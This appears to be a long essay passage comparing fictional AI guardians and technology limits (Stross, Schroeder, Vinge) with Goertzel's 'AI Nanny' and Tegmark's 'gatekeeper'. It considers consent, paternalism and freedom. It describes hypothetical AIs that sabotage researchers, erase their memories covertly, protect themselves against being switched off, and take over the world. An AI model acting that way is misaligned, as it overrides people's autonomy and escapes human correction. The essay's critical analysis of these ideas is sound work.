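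This makes a better case for the Eschaton's restraint than the humanoids do, at least where the harm is a bad society. Nobody can remove a class system without changing how everyone under it lives, and even a very clever guardian might get that wrong. Stopping a fleet from bombing a planet is much simpler, because the people on the ground can go on living as they did before.

The remaining difficulty is that the Eschaton punishes whole planets. If it enforced a rule against mass murder in the same way, it would destroy the ReMastered's worlds for what their leaders did to Moscow, and kill everyone those leaders had enslaved. Moscow's fleet was about to punish New Dresden in much the same way.

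## Did anyone agree to the limit, and can they leave it?

The Eschaton can destroy a planet for breaking a rule that nobody there agreed to. A limit is easier to defend if the people under it accepted it, or at least stay under it by choice. That depends on whether they know about the limit, whether they or their ancestors chose it, and whether they can leave or change it.

| | Eschaton | Virga | Slow Zone |
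|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know about it? | Yes, from the message on every colony world | Hardly anyone does | They know what fails, but not that it works elsewhere |
| Did they or their ancestors choose it? | No | The builders presumably did, but nobody since | No |
| Can they leave? | They can change planets, but the rule applies on all of them | Yes, if they know there is an outside and can survive there | In principle, by flying a very long way in the right direction |
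| Can they change it? | No, unless they can replace the Eschaton | Whoever holds the key to Candesce can, for everyone at once | No |

People under the Eschaton at least know the rule, and some worlds have agreed to UN inspections. But their agreement is with Earth, and a government that dislikes the rule itself has nobody to appeal to.

Humans can leave the Slow Zone, and some did, since Ravna's people live in the Beyond. But leaving is hardly a real option. At 0.3 of the speed of light, a ship needs more than 3,300 years to travel a thousand light years, and the travellers in *A Deepness in the Sky* don't know the Beyond exists.

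In 1748 the philosopher David Hume criticised the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared it to telling a man that he has accepted a captain's authority by staying on the ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and can only leave by jumping into the sea. The Eschaton's colonists, who woke up on other planets, are in a similar position. The Children in Vinge's third novel are an even closer match, because they were asleep when their parents' ship took them to the Tines' world.

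### Born in Virga

Virga is a harder case because somebody probably did agree to the limit. If the builders moved in themselves, they knew what they were giving up and what they were escaping. But that was centuries ago. Apart from a few visitors, everyone in Virga now was born under the field, and most have never heard of it.

Parents make this kind of decision all the time. A couple who emigrate choose a language, a climate and a standard of medical care for children they don't have yet. They can't ask the children's permission, and most people don't think they need it, partly because the children can move away when they grow up. So the builders weren't necessarily wrong to choose for their descendants, but it's a bigger problem that the descendants never get a chance to reconsider.

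Virga's people don't get a say in the limit because they don't know that anybody chose it, and finding out is dangerous. In the prologue to *Ashes of Candesce*, Schroeder writes that Antaea's sister Telen wondered what lay beyond Virga's walls, found out, and was "more than killed" for it.

If the Home Guard told everyone the truth and held a vote, more people would know that there was a switch to look for. The result would also bind the losers, because the field covers everyone or no one. If the majority voted to turn it off, they would expose everyone else to Artificial Nature. Individual consent can't work for the field as it does for surgery, where one patient can refuse an operation without cancelling anybody else's.

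Letting people leave would be more practical. Advanced technology works in Aethyr, the neighboring balloon, so if Virgans knew about Aethyr and could get there safely, those who stayed would be meaningfully accepting the field. For now, moving there would be bleak. Letson describes Leal and a few other survivors trudging across Aethyr's frozen inner skin and dodging falling ice, and the city where the Renaissance refugees live is otherwise empty. But people could improve Aethyr without putting anyone in Virga at risk.

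### The gardeners of Ventus

In Schroeder's first novel, *Ventus* (2000), machines that were supposed to be servants enforce a limit that nobody chose. Humans sent a probe to seed the planet Ventus with nanotechnology, and AIs called the Winds used it to create breathable air and fertile soil. They also built cities and mansions for the settlers. But when the settlers arrived, the Winds didn't recognise them and destroyed all their high technology, according to Reactor's review. They have done the same to every later landing.

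The Winds see people as wildlife that belongs in the landscape, but they see people's machines as a threat to an ecosystem that would turn poisonous without constant care. But a Publishers Weekly review that Schroeder reproduces on his website says the Winds crush anything or anyone that upsets the balance. They have also stirred up a civil war against Queen Galas, the most egalitarian ruler in the planet's history.

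*Ventus* (Schroeder, 2023, the free Spanish edition) opens with a smaller case of the same mistake. Masons are repairing a wall when a silvery machine that lives inside it flows over a workman called Ryman and starts to suffocate him. The young foreman, Jordan Mason, realises that Ryman was sweating and that the machine, which isn't one of the Winds, is trying to seal him like a leak. Jordan soaks himself so that the machine will move to him, then jumps into a pond.

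People on Ventus police each other out of fear of their guardians, much as the UN does in Stross's novels. Just before the accident, Ryman says they ought to destroy a visiting official's steam wagon for safety.

The people of Ventus know that the Winds exist and what angers them, but they think the Winds are gods and don't know that their own ancestors had the Winds made to tend the planet. They can't leave, because the Winds destroy ships. Getting rid of the Winds would ruin the planet, just as blowing up Candesce would freeze Virga.

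Humans might be able to persuade the Winds to change. Jordan eventually learns to speak to them, and a Booklist review on Schroeder's website says they are divided into pro-human and antihuman camps. However, in an article that Schroeder quotes, Will Sargent explains that a human can pick up a grain of sand and talk to it but has no hope of talking to the desert, which is the collective intelligence of billions of grains.

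Schroeder calls what happened to the Winds "thalience". The novel defines this, in a passage quoted by Reactor, as an attempt to give nature a voice that isn't a human voice in disguise. Reactor's reviewer says humans see it as rebellion, while the Winds see it as what makes them capable of having a point of view. The settlers' ancestors agreed to build something that would look after a planet for people, but not to what it became. Even the best-informed founders of a guardian run the risk that it will become something they didn't agree to.

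### Tech locks

*Lady of Mazes* (2005), a prequel to *Ventus*, comes much closer to a limit that people choose for themselves. It begins on Teven Coronal, a ringworld (an enormous ring in space, inhabited on its inner surface). On his page about the novel, Schroeder quotes a review by Paul Witcover, which says that Teven's millions of inhabitants live in overlapping realities called manifolds. Each manifold has its own history, mythology and technology. The people of Westerhaven are cosmopolitan and enjoy complicated machines, while those in Raven live among talking animals and avoid obvious technology.

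"Tech locks" keep the manifolds apart. Schroeder, in *The Tech Locks*, gives the reason for them as "technology is legislation". In theory anyone can refuse to use a telephone or an electric light, but in practice people have to keep up with everyone else. Qiingi Voicewalker, a character from Raven, compares a technology to a silverfish because nobody has just one in the house. He says technologies come in families, and each family brings a way of life.

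Suppose the shopkeepers in a village all like to have their evenings free. One of them gets a telephone and starts taking orders at night. Customers get telephones so they can call him, and soon the other shops have to answer calls at night too or lose business, although nobody in the village voted to give up their evenings.

Qiingi explains how his ancestors dealt with this:

1. They drew the family trees of all the technologies. This is complicated because the families overlap and shift over time.
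2. They built a "meta-technology" that could suppress any other technology.
3. People tell it what way of life they want.
4. It removes the families of technology that work against that way of life.

In the example, the locks would stop telephones from working for everyone in that village, so no shopkeeper would lose business by not having one. A neighbouring community could keep its telephones. Candesce, by contrast, stops the same machines from working throughout Virga.

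The locks are software. They are powerful because Teven is full of programmable matter and implants connect people's brains to a virtual reality called inscape. They can also block interaction between people in different manifolds who share the same physical space, or allow it under strict conditions.

Schroeder presents the locks as a way for people to take back control of their lives, allowing unlimited technological progress for those who want it and a farming utopia for those who don't. He contrasts this with *Singularity Sky*, where he says the casual introduction of advanced technology wipes out an entire culture. His description goes further than Stross's own account, in which most of the survivors drifted back to what they knew. Schroeder's main complaint is that people in such stories can have any power they like except the power to refuse.

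It is less clear how much choice the locks give people. The Strange Horizons reviewer, Ursula Pflug, points out that people on Teven can choose among the manifolds but can't design them. The founders designed them hundreds of years ago, and hardly anyone seems to question them. The founders also hid the existence of the outside world from their descendants. People on Teven therefore have only a limited choice, though Virgans have none.

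Qiingi's argument also creates a problem for consent. He says that even one foreign tool does harm, because it constantly reminds people that they could live another way. If so, a manifold survives partly by keeping alternatives out of sight, but nobody can meaningfully agree to a way of life without knowing them. A child who grows up in Raven and never visits Westerhaven hasn't chosen Raven. The novel's heroine, Livia Kodaly, works as a diplomat between manifolds, so at least some people cross over.

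The locks fail when followers of an AI called 3340 find a way to dissolve them. First, "Impossibles" appear in Raven, objects such as robots that the locks should have kept out. Then strangers arrive with more of them, claiming to be the ancestors of Raven's people. They say they have come to bring everyone back from a fantasy to reality, but according to Strange Horizons, 3340 wants to replace the separate cultures with a single one. As with Candesce, every community depends on the same system, so an intruder who gets control of it doesn't have to persuade the communities one by one.

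The people of Teven are also badly prepared to live without their technology. When Livia and her friend Aaron were children, the system crashed in one area. Most of the survivors eventually died or lost hope, because they couldn't grasp that the thunderstorm was real and that they had no food or water.

Livia, Aaron and Qiingi escape to look for help and find the Archipelago, where inscape has no locks and powerful AIs called anecliptics quietly maintain what Witcover calls "a sterile peace and order". They save Teven, but its people can't forget what they have learned about the outside world. According to Strange Horizons, the locks then spread across the galaxy, because most people who hear about them want them. This is probably the closest any of these novels comes to real consent, since the new users have lived without the locks and know what they are giving up. Their children won't have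 lived without them, but unlike Virga's children, they will be able to move to other manifolds.

### For their own good

Protecting people without asking them is paternalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for it. The act must interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy. The person must not have consented, and people who don't know what is going on count as not having consented. Whoever interferes must do so only because they think it will benefit that person.

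Only some of the limits are paternalistic. The Eschaton's ban meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it protects the Eschaton. The Winds protect an ecosystem. The Slow Zone could be paternalistic only if somebody made it for the good of the people inside. Williamson's humanoids, who take away the kitchen knives, clearly meet all three conditions, and the anecliptics probably do too.

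Virga's field is only partly paternalistic. Its builders may have wanted to protect their descendants, but they were also protecting themselves. The field also protects Virgans from each other, since one admiral who wants radar can endanger everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes paternalism from rules against pollution, which prevent harm to people who never agreed to it. The field is more like a pollution rule than a seat belt law.

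The secrecy around the field is harder to justify in this way. Withholding information from people who have a right to it also counts as interference, and Virgans themselves would benefit most from knowing why they live as they do. Still, the motives for secrecy are mixed. When the government of Abyss blames a capital bug for the disappearances near Sere, it says it wants to calm people's fears, but it is also worried about its trade agreements.

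John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge suggests what a more respectful guardian would do. Suppose a man is about to cross the bridge, and you can't warn him because you don't speak his language. "Soft" paternalists say you may hold him back until you find out whether he knows about the danger. If he does and still wants to cross, you have to let him. By this standard, somebody should tell Virgans about Artificial Nature and then let anyone who still wants to leave do so. Instead, the field has held them back for centuries, and nobody has told them about the danger.

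Some philosophers think paternalism is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motivation. Virgans who knew what happened when Mahallan kept the field off might well agree to have a field, but perhaps not the existing one if it also rules out medical machines that threaten nobody. Relying on hypothetical consent is also convenient for a guardian, because people might reject the limit in a real vote.

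### A master who leaves you alone

The Eschaton isn't paternalistic and hardly ever interferes with most people. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, its subjects have a great deal of it. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew on older republican writers to develop a different account, which he named freedom as non-domination in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes a definition on which people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis".

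The usual example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone but could whip him tomorrow without breaking any law. Republicans say the slave is unfree however well the master behaves, because the master's power makes him a slave, whether or not the master uses it. The 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* says that people under such masters "sink or swim, depending on their say-so."

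Another standard example closely resembles the case of the Eschaton. An empire gives the people of a colony no political rights but has little interest in governing them, so it rarely interferes. If they revolt and set up their own government, it may well pass more laws than the empire did, but most people would still say they had become freer. The eighteenth-century writer Joseph Priestley made a similar point about Britain's American colonies, arguing that if a parliament could make them pay one penny, it could make them pay their last.

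"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, not random or unjust. A slave who learns to read his master's moods will suffer less, but he is no freer. Similarly, predicting the Eschaton makes a government safer but gives it no control over it. The Eschaton could still add a rule or move everyone again, and no court or parliament could overrule it.

So on Pettit's account the Eschaton's subjects are unfree. One objection is that non-domination is only a confusing name for being secure against interference, an argument that goes back at least to William Paley in 1785. If the Eschaton were certain never to add another rule, it is hard to say what its subjects would be missing. Republicans answer that even a very kind master dominates people, and that the remedy is to reduce his power or their dependence on him, not to improve his character.

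This answer works better for slavery than for the Eschaton, because a legislature can abolish slavery but no human government can abolish or even weaken the Eschaton. Its subjects may have little to hope for except that it stays well disposed toward them. Pettit's account at least explains why they shouldn't mistake its restraint for a right.

Pettit's own terms also allow a partial defense of the Eschaton. Someone with a time machine might be able to prevent another person from ever having existed, which is more power than any slave owner has had. The ban denies that power to everyone except the Eschaton. Non-domination comes in degrees, so people may be freer with one distant master than with thousands of possible ones.

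A defender might also compare the Eschaton to a parent, since most people think it is good for children to be under their parents' power. But good parents want their children to become independent, while the Eschaton tolerates people only as long as they can't threaten it. Parents also have to answer to courts and neighbours if they hurt their children.

### Can a law of nature be a master?

Pettit's definition of domination covers only power that one person or group has over another, so a law of nature can't dominate anybody. The Slow Zone therefore doesn't make its inhabitants unfree, even though they will never have a thinking machine or a faster-than-light ship. Colonists under the Eschaton can have both, but they are unfree because it has power over them.

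This sounds odd, but it follows if freedom depends on how people stand towards each other, because nobody has to flatter a law of nature or worry about offending it. The Slow Zone isn't necessarily the better place to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a society might have no arbitrary power and still regulate its members' lives down to the tiniest detail, and few people would want to live there. A reasonable person could accept a master in exchange for a cornucopia machine and a long life.

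Pettit's verdict on the Slow Zone depends on who made it and whether they can still move its boundaries. If superhuman beings made the Zones and still have that power, everyone in the galaxy lives at their mercy, even though daily life would be no different. That isn't so if the makers are dead or have lost the power. The people of the Beyond certainly have a master for a few minutes at the end of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, when Pham moves the boundary without asking any of them.

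Candesce can't dominate Virgans either, because it is a machine with no judgement of its own, but the person with the key can, even if they never use it.

### Could the Eschaton tie its own hands?

Suppose the Eschaton tried to stop being a master by reprogramming itself so that it could never add a second rule or punish a planet that hadn't broken the first. Whether this would work depends on what makes power arbitrary, which republican political theorists disagree about.

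On one view, power isn't arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by rules that everyone concerned knows and that hold up when circumstances change. The Eschaton could come close to meeting this test by changing itself so that it had to follow such rules, but its subjects would need to be able to check that the change was real and permanent. Humans could hardly inspect a mind like that. The Eschaton can also send information into its own past, so it might be able to undo a promise by preventing itself from ever making it.

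On the other view, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can then refuse her a drink, but he isn't her master, because he is following her instructions and she can get the key back the next day. The Eschaton is more like a Bob who took the key without asking and then promised to follow rules he had written himself. Andrea wouldn't control that Bob's power over her, even if he kept his promise forever.

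To pass this second test, the Eschaton would have to let people set the terms and change them. It could copy Andrea's arrangement by agreeing to lift the ban if, say, nine-tenths of the settled worlds asked for it and then asked again a century later. The delay would protect against a brief panic or a single reckless government. But the ban exists to keep the Eschaton alive, so it would be risking its life on a vote, and nothing it does in the novels suggests that it would accept that risk.

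The more tightly a guardian binds itself without giving people control over it, the more it resembles a law of nature. Its subjects would no longer have to fear its whims, but it couldn't correct a bad rule or make an exception. An Eschaton that could act only against time travel couldn't have stopped Moscow's revenge fleet, even if everyone on New Dresden had asked it to.

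## Has anyone proposed such a guardian for real AI?

Two proposals come close. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that people might build an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat smarter than humans that would delay the singularity until people understood it better. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark described a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose only task is to stop anyone from creating another. The gatekeeper is almost a pure minimal-rule guardian, while the Nanny would have many more tasks.

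### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argues that nobody can halt technology, and that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage with less money and education. He doubts that countries would hold back voluntarily. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expects that China and Russia would see an opportunity. Vinge made much the same argument about bans in 1993.

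The ideal solution would be what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Friendly AI, a vastly superhuman machine that acts for the benefit of humans and keeps doing so as it rewrites itself. Goertzel thinks nobody has any idea how to build one. The Nanny is supposed to be easier to build and to give people time to find out how to build a Friendly AI.

The guardian would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and would control a huge number of robots, along with factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Goertzel wants it to be only modestly superhuman, and suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. That is a large gap to call modest, since apes have no say in what humans do with them.

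The Nanny's designers would program it with these goals:

- It should not change its goals or quickly raise its own intelligence.
- It should hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It should help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- It should prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
- It should avoid doing things that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
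- It should listen to thoughtful people who think it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But his Nanny would hand people on to a smarter guardian rather than leave them in charge of themselves. The 200 years are also only a placeholder. If people still had no answer by then, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), he even considers a Nanny that puts off the singularity forever.

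He didn't much like the idea. He compared the Nanny to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary, and asked his readers to suggest something better.

### Tegmark's gatekeeper

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) presents the gatekeeper as one of twelve futures for readers to choose between and doesn't recommend it. He credits the idea to his fellow physicist Anthony Aguirre.

Tegmark introduces the gatekeeper as a way to fix another of the twelve futures, which he takes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). In that future, robots make whatever people ask for, designs are free, and everybody has a guaranteed income. Tegmark doubts that it would last, because technology would keep improving until something became superintelligent. A gatekeeper would prevent that and leave humans in charge of everything else.

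The gatekeeper would have to keep its one goal while it improved itself to the level of superintelligence. It would then use the least intrusive surveillance that could detect people trying to build a rival, and would stop them in the least disruptive way that worked:

1. It spreads ideas that praise human self-determination and the avoidance of superintelligence.
2. If some researchers carry on regardless, it tries to discourage them.
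3. If that fails, it distracts them.
4. As a last resort it sabotages their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to erase the memory of their progress from their brains and computers.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn's (2017) summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes life under a gatekeeper. There would be plenty of helper robots, slightly less intelligent than humans, as well as cyborgs, but technological progress would be "forever stymied".

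### How they compare with the novels

| | Eschaton | Virga's field | Slow Zone | AI Nanny | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Violating causality in its past | Advanced machines that process information | Faster-than-light travel and superhuman minds | Any technology that threatens its goals | Another superintelligence |
| Who decides there has been a breach? | The Eschaton | Nobody | Nobody | The Nanny | The gatekeeper |
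| How much watching does it need? | Inspectors, spies and messages from the future | None, though the Home Guard patrols the skin | None | Worldwide, online and off | As little as will work |
| What is the penalty? | From sabotage to the death of a planet | The machine fails | The machine or mind fails | Goertzel doesn't specify one | From persuasion to erased memories |
| Can anyone repeal it? | No | Whoever holds the key | Only by moving the boundary | It hands over to another AI within 200 years | No |

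The gatekeeper resembles a gentler Eschaton. It can try several milder measures before sabotage, and it doesn't punish the neighbours. But it could act more secretly than the Eschaton, which put its rule on a monument. A researcher who lost her memory of a year's work would not know she had anything to complain about, and nobody else could count how often this happened.

The Nanny's ban is closer to the Eschaton's motive than to its rule, because it covers anything that might get in the Nanny's way. A device for switching the Nanny off would presumably be banned. Goertzel also wants the Nanny to listen when people tell it that it has gone wrong, but his sketch doesn't rank these two goals.

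The Nanny's mandate to end disease and scarcity also makes it resemble Williamson's humanoids, who took away the kitchen knives. Unlike them, it has the rule about majorities, which would probably stop it from taking the knives but is a weak protection for anybody in a minority. If a "strong majority" means two-thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60 per cent of people would hate. It would also judge for itself what people would think, without having to ask them.

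Tegmark also describes a "protector god" that does more than the gatekeeper but interferes just as discreetly. It secretly looks after people, and might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. It still lets some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal that it exists. The Eschaton can't give that reason for standing by, since everyone already knows it exists.

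### Defining the ban

Anyone enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have to decide what the ban covers. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, raise this problem for governments that might want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. They know of no way to distinguish work towards AGI from ordinary, specialised software clearly enough for a law. They ask how clever a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot would have to be before the government banned it. A workshop of about a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for AGI and reached no definite conclusion.

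A superintelligent gatekeeper could work out where each project was heading, so it wouldn't need a test that a civil servant could apply. This answers the objection for the guardian, but not for the people under it. A programmer improving a translation program couldn't tell how close she was to the limit. The Eschaton's ban is at least about physics, yet readers of *Singularity Sky* still can't agree on whether the fleet's plan would have broken it.

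The line is even harder to draw when people are part of the system. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence are networks of users and links between brains and computers. In *Manna*, implants connect everyone who wants it to a shared network, which Tegmark suspects might itself become superintelligent. A gatekeeper would have to decide when a group of connected people had become a rival, and stopping them would mean interfering with their minds instead of a laboratory's computers.

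### Watching everyone

The gatekeeper's promise to watch no more than necessary is reassuring only if little surveillance is needed. Goertzel assumes that dangerous technology gets easier to build, so the number of people worth watching should grow. Goertzel and Pitt also point out that other countries can detect the physical effects of a nuclear test from far away, while a country secretly working on AGI would be much harder to catch. The least intrusive surveillance that works might therefore have to cover everyone with a good computer.

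Goertzel replies that surveillance is improving quickly anyway, for more ordinary reasons. He cites David Brin's *The Transparent Society* for the prediction that everybody will soon be able to see what everybody else is doing. But being able to watch each other would give people some protection against abuse that they would lack under the Nanny, because nobody could keep a useful watch on it.

The better defence of a machine that watches is that human surveillance may be worse. Tegmark thinks humans could give up a whole range of technology only under a global totalitarian state, because any group that refused would grow rich and powerful enough to take over. He quotes a former officer of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, who recalled that his department could tap only forty phones at a time. Modern computers remove that limit. A human secret police that could listen to every conversation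 would probably not stop at AI research. A gatekeeper whose only goal was to police AI research might ignore everything else, as the Eschaton ignores the New Republic's politics.

This is a fair point in favour of the gatekeeper if it works as designed. But the surveillance system would still be there if somebody else got control of it.

### What people would miss

A ceiling that stops superintelligence also rules out whatever it would have invented. Tegmark suggests, for example, that people might need a superintelligence's help to spread beyond the Solar System. The more immediate worry is losing the medical advances it would have made.

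The Nanny is supposed to deal with this by curing diseases itself. Goertzel considers the case in which somebody works out how to build a Friendly AI after only 20 years, and everyone has to wait another 180 for it. He isn't troubled, because he expects that nobody will be dying in the meantime, and he recommends patience. He is assuming that the Nanny could abolish death without being allowed to get much cleverer. If it can't, nearly eleven billion people would die during the wait, at the current rate of about sixty million a year. A Friendly AI might have saved many of them, though not necessarily all.

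The gatekeeper wouldn't cure anyone, and Tegmark adds that it wouldn't try to prevent great suffering or even human extinction, as long as nobody built a rival. People would therefore still face all their other risks for as long as the ceiling lasted. He thinks the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is very unlikely to be as low as one in a thousand. Even at that rate, the chance of a war would be about 18 per cent over 200 years, and the chance of getting through 10,000 years without one would be 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.005 per cent. These figures assume a constant yearly risk, and people might reduce it without a superintelligence's help. But because the risk adds up over time, it matters whether a ceiling has an end date, particularly if the guardian ignores everything else.

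Mistakes may be harder to fix than diseases. Goertzel imagines being asked what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo it, and answers only "Oops." Elsewhere he sensibly advises getting to know the Nanny before giving it too much power, but a system that behaves well with a little power may behave differently when it controls every robot in the world.

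### Building a safe guardian

The most awkward objection is that people would have to make the guardian safe before it could make AI safe. LessWrong's wiki page *Nanny AI* attributes a version of this objection to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that a safe Nanny would require solutions to most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If so, a Nanny would give people little extra time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most of them before switching it on.

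Goertzel finds it wholly implausible that the Nanny would be harder to build than Friendly AI. He thinks the hardest part of Friendly AI is making sure that a machine keeps its goals while it radically rewrites itself. The Nanny isn't supposed to rewrite itself, so its builders can skip that problem.

His reply doesn't help the gatekeeper, which has to keep its goal through this kind of self-improvement. But the gatekeeper's goal is much simpler than the Nanny's. The Nanny has to understand what counts as disease, scarcity and the will of the majority, which brings back much of the problem of explaining human values to a machine. Each design avoids one of these problems and keeps the other. A machine with one goal and no self-improvement might avoid both, but it would also have to be strong enough to stop everybody else's machines.

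A guardian might also turn on the people it was guarding. Goertzel answers that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology, and that a machine has no reason to become greedy. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would want to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goals. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to machines that compete with others of roughly equal strength, and the Nanny would have no such competitors.

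This conclusion seems hasty. The Nanny's designers would have told it to stop anything that threatened its work, so it would have a reason to protect itself even without competitors. Like the Nanny, the Eschaton isn't greedy, but it still destroys planets.

Somebody also has to build the guardian before anyone builds a dangerous rival. One commenter on Goertzel's article thought that several human-level AIs would appear at about the same time, and that the Nanny might not be the strongest. Goertzel accepts that installing it would take either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group acting without permission. The builders might include a secret password that made the Nanny obey only them. He suggests that fear of being kidnapped and tortured for the password would deter them. It would be better to make adding one impossible, and he does say that an open, international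 and democratic project would lower the risk.

### Later proposals

Aguirre, who gave Tegmark the idea of the gatekeeper, has since argued for a ceiling with no guardian. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) disputes the claim that superintelligence is inevitable and wants governments to keep it from being built, partly by capping computing power. He also hopes that software will one day be able to prove mathematically that an AI has certain properties, such as that a human can shut it down. People can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he admits that doing this for an AI is very ambitious.

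A cap on computing power resembles Candesce's field more than the Eschaton. It limits what machines can do, so nobody has to judge what a researcher intends. People would also give up much less than Virgans do, because smaller AI models could still run. But governments would control the cap, and one that was losing a war would have a reason to lift it, as Admiral Fanning had a reason to switch off the field.

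Goertzel has also argued for building AGI faster. In an undated interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira introduces him as someone who thinks AGI is more likely to do good if people develop it openly and no small group controls it. That needn't rule out a Nanny, since he wanted an open project to build it. But he told Shapira that a machine with human-level intelligence could revise its own code and build itself new hardware, after which progress would speed up. If he is right, machines without the Nanny's restrictions might overtake it soon after they reached its level, so it would have very little time to find and stop them.

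### Stories as evidence

People already use fiction to argue about guardians. Another reader responded to Goertzel's article by asking whether he had watched *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. The question is natural, but the plot may have been shaped more by the needs of a thriller than by what computers would do.

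Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* surveys the tools people use to think about where AI might lead, and concludes that none can predict this reliably. The tools can still widen the range of futures people consider and provide a shared language for discussing them.

The three series aren't evidence that a guardian or a technology ceiling would keep humans safe. Stross, Schroeder and Vinge wanted to tell stories about humans, which depended on humans surviving, and then devised limits that made those stories possible.

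We also can't infer from the disasters in the novels how often a real suppression field would fail, because a series in which nobody ever switched the field off would be dull.

A novelist can work out what a rule would mean in a situation that a short proposal leaves out, and readers can check the reasoning whatever they think of the plot. Tegmark explains in a sentence or two that the gatekeeper wouldn't prevent great suffering. In *Iron Sunrise*, eight hundred million people on New Dresden are waiting for a fleet that breaks no rule. Goertzel worries that the Nanny's developers might keep a secret password. *Sun of Suns* shows that the person who uses something like it may be a decent officer who means to give it back after the battle.

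Virga also suggests a problem with the Nanny's end date. Two hundred years is about eight generations, so nobody who agreed to the Nanny would live to see it hand over control unless it had abolished death. Virga's people forgot why they had a barrier. The Nanny's last subjects might likewise know little about what their ancestors had been waiting for, but they would still have to judge whether its successor was any good.

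Novels can also mislead by making some dangers more vivid than others. Readers of *Iron Sunrise* will remember the exploding star. A researcher forgetting her own discovery would be less dramatic, but under a gatekeeper it might be the more common harm.
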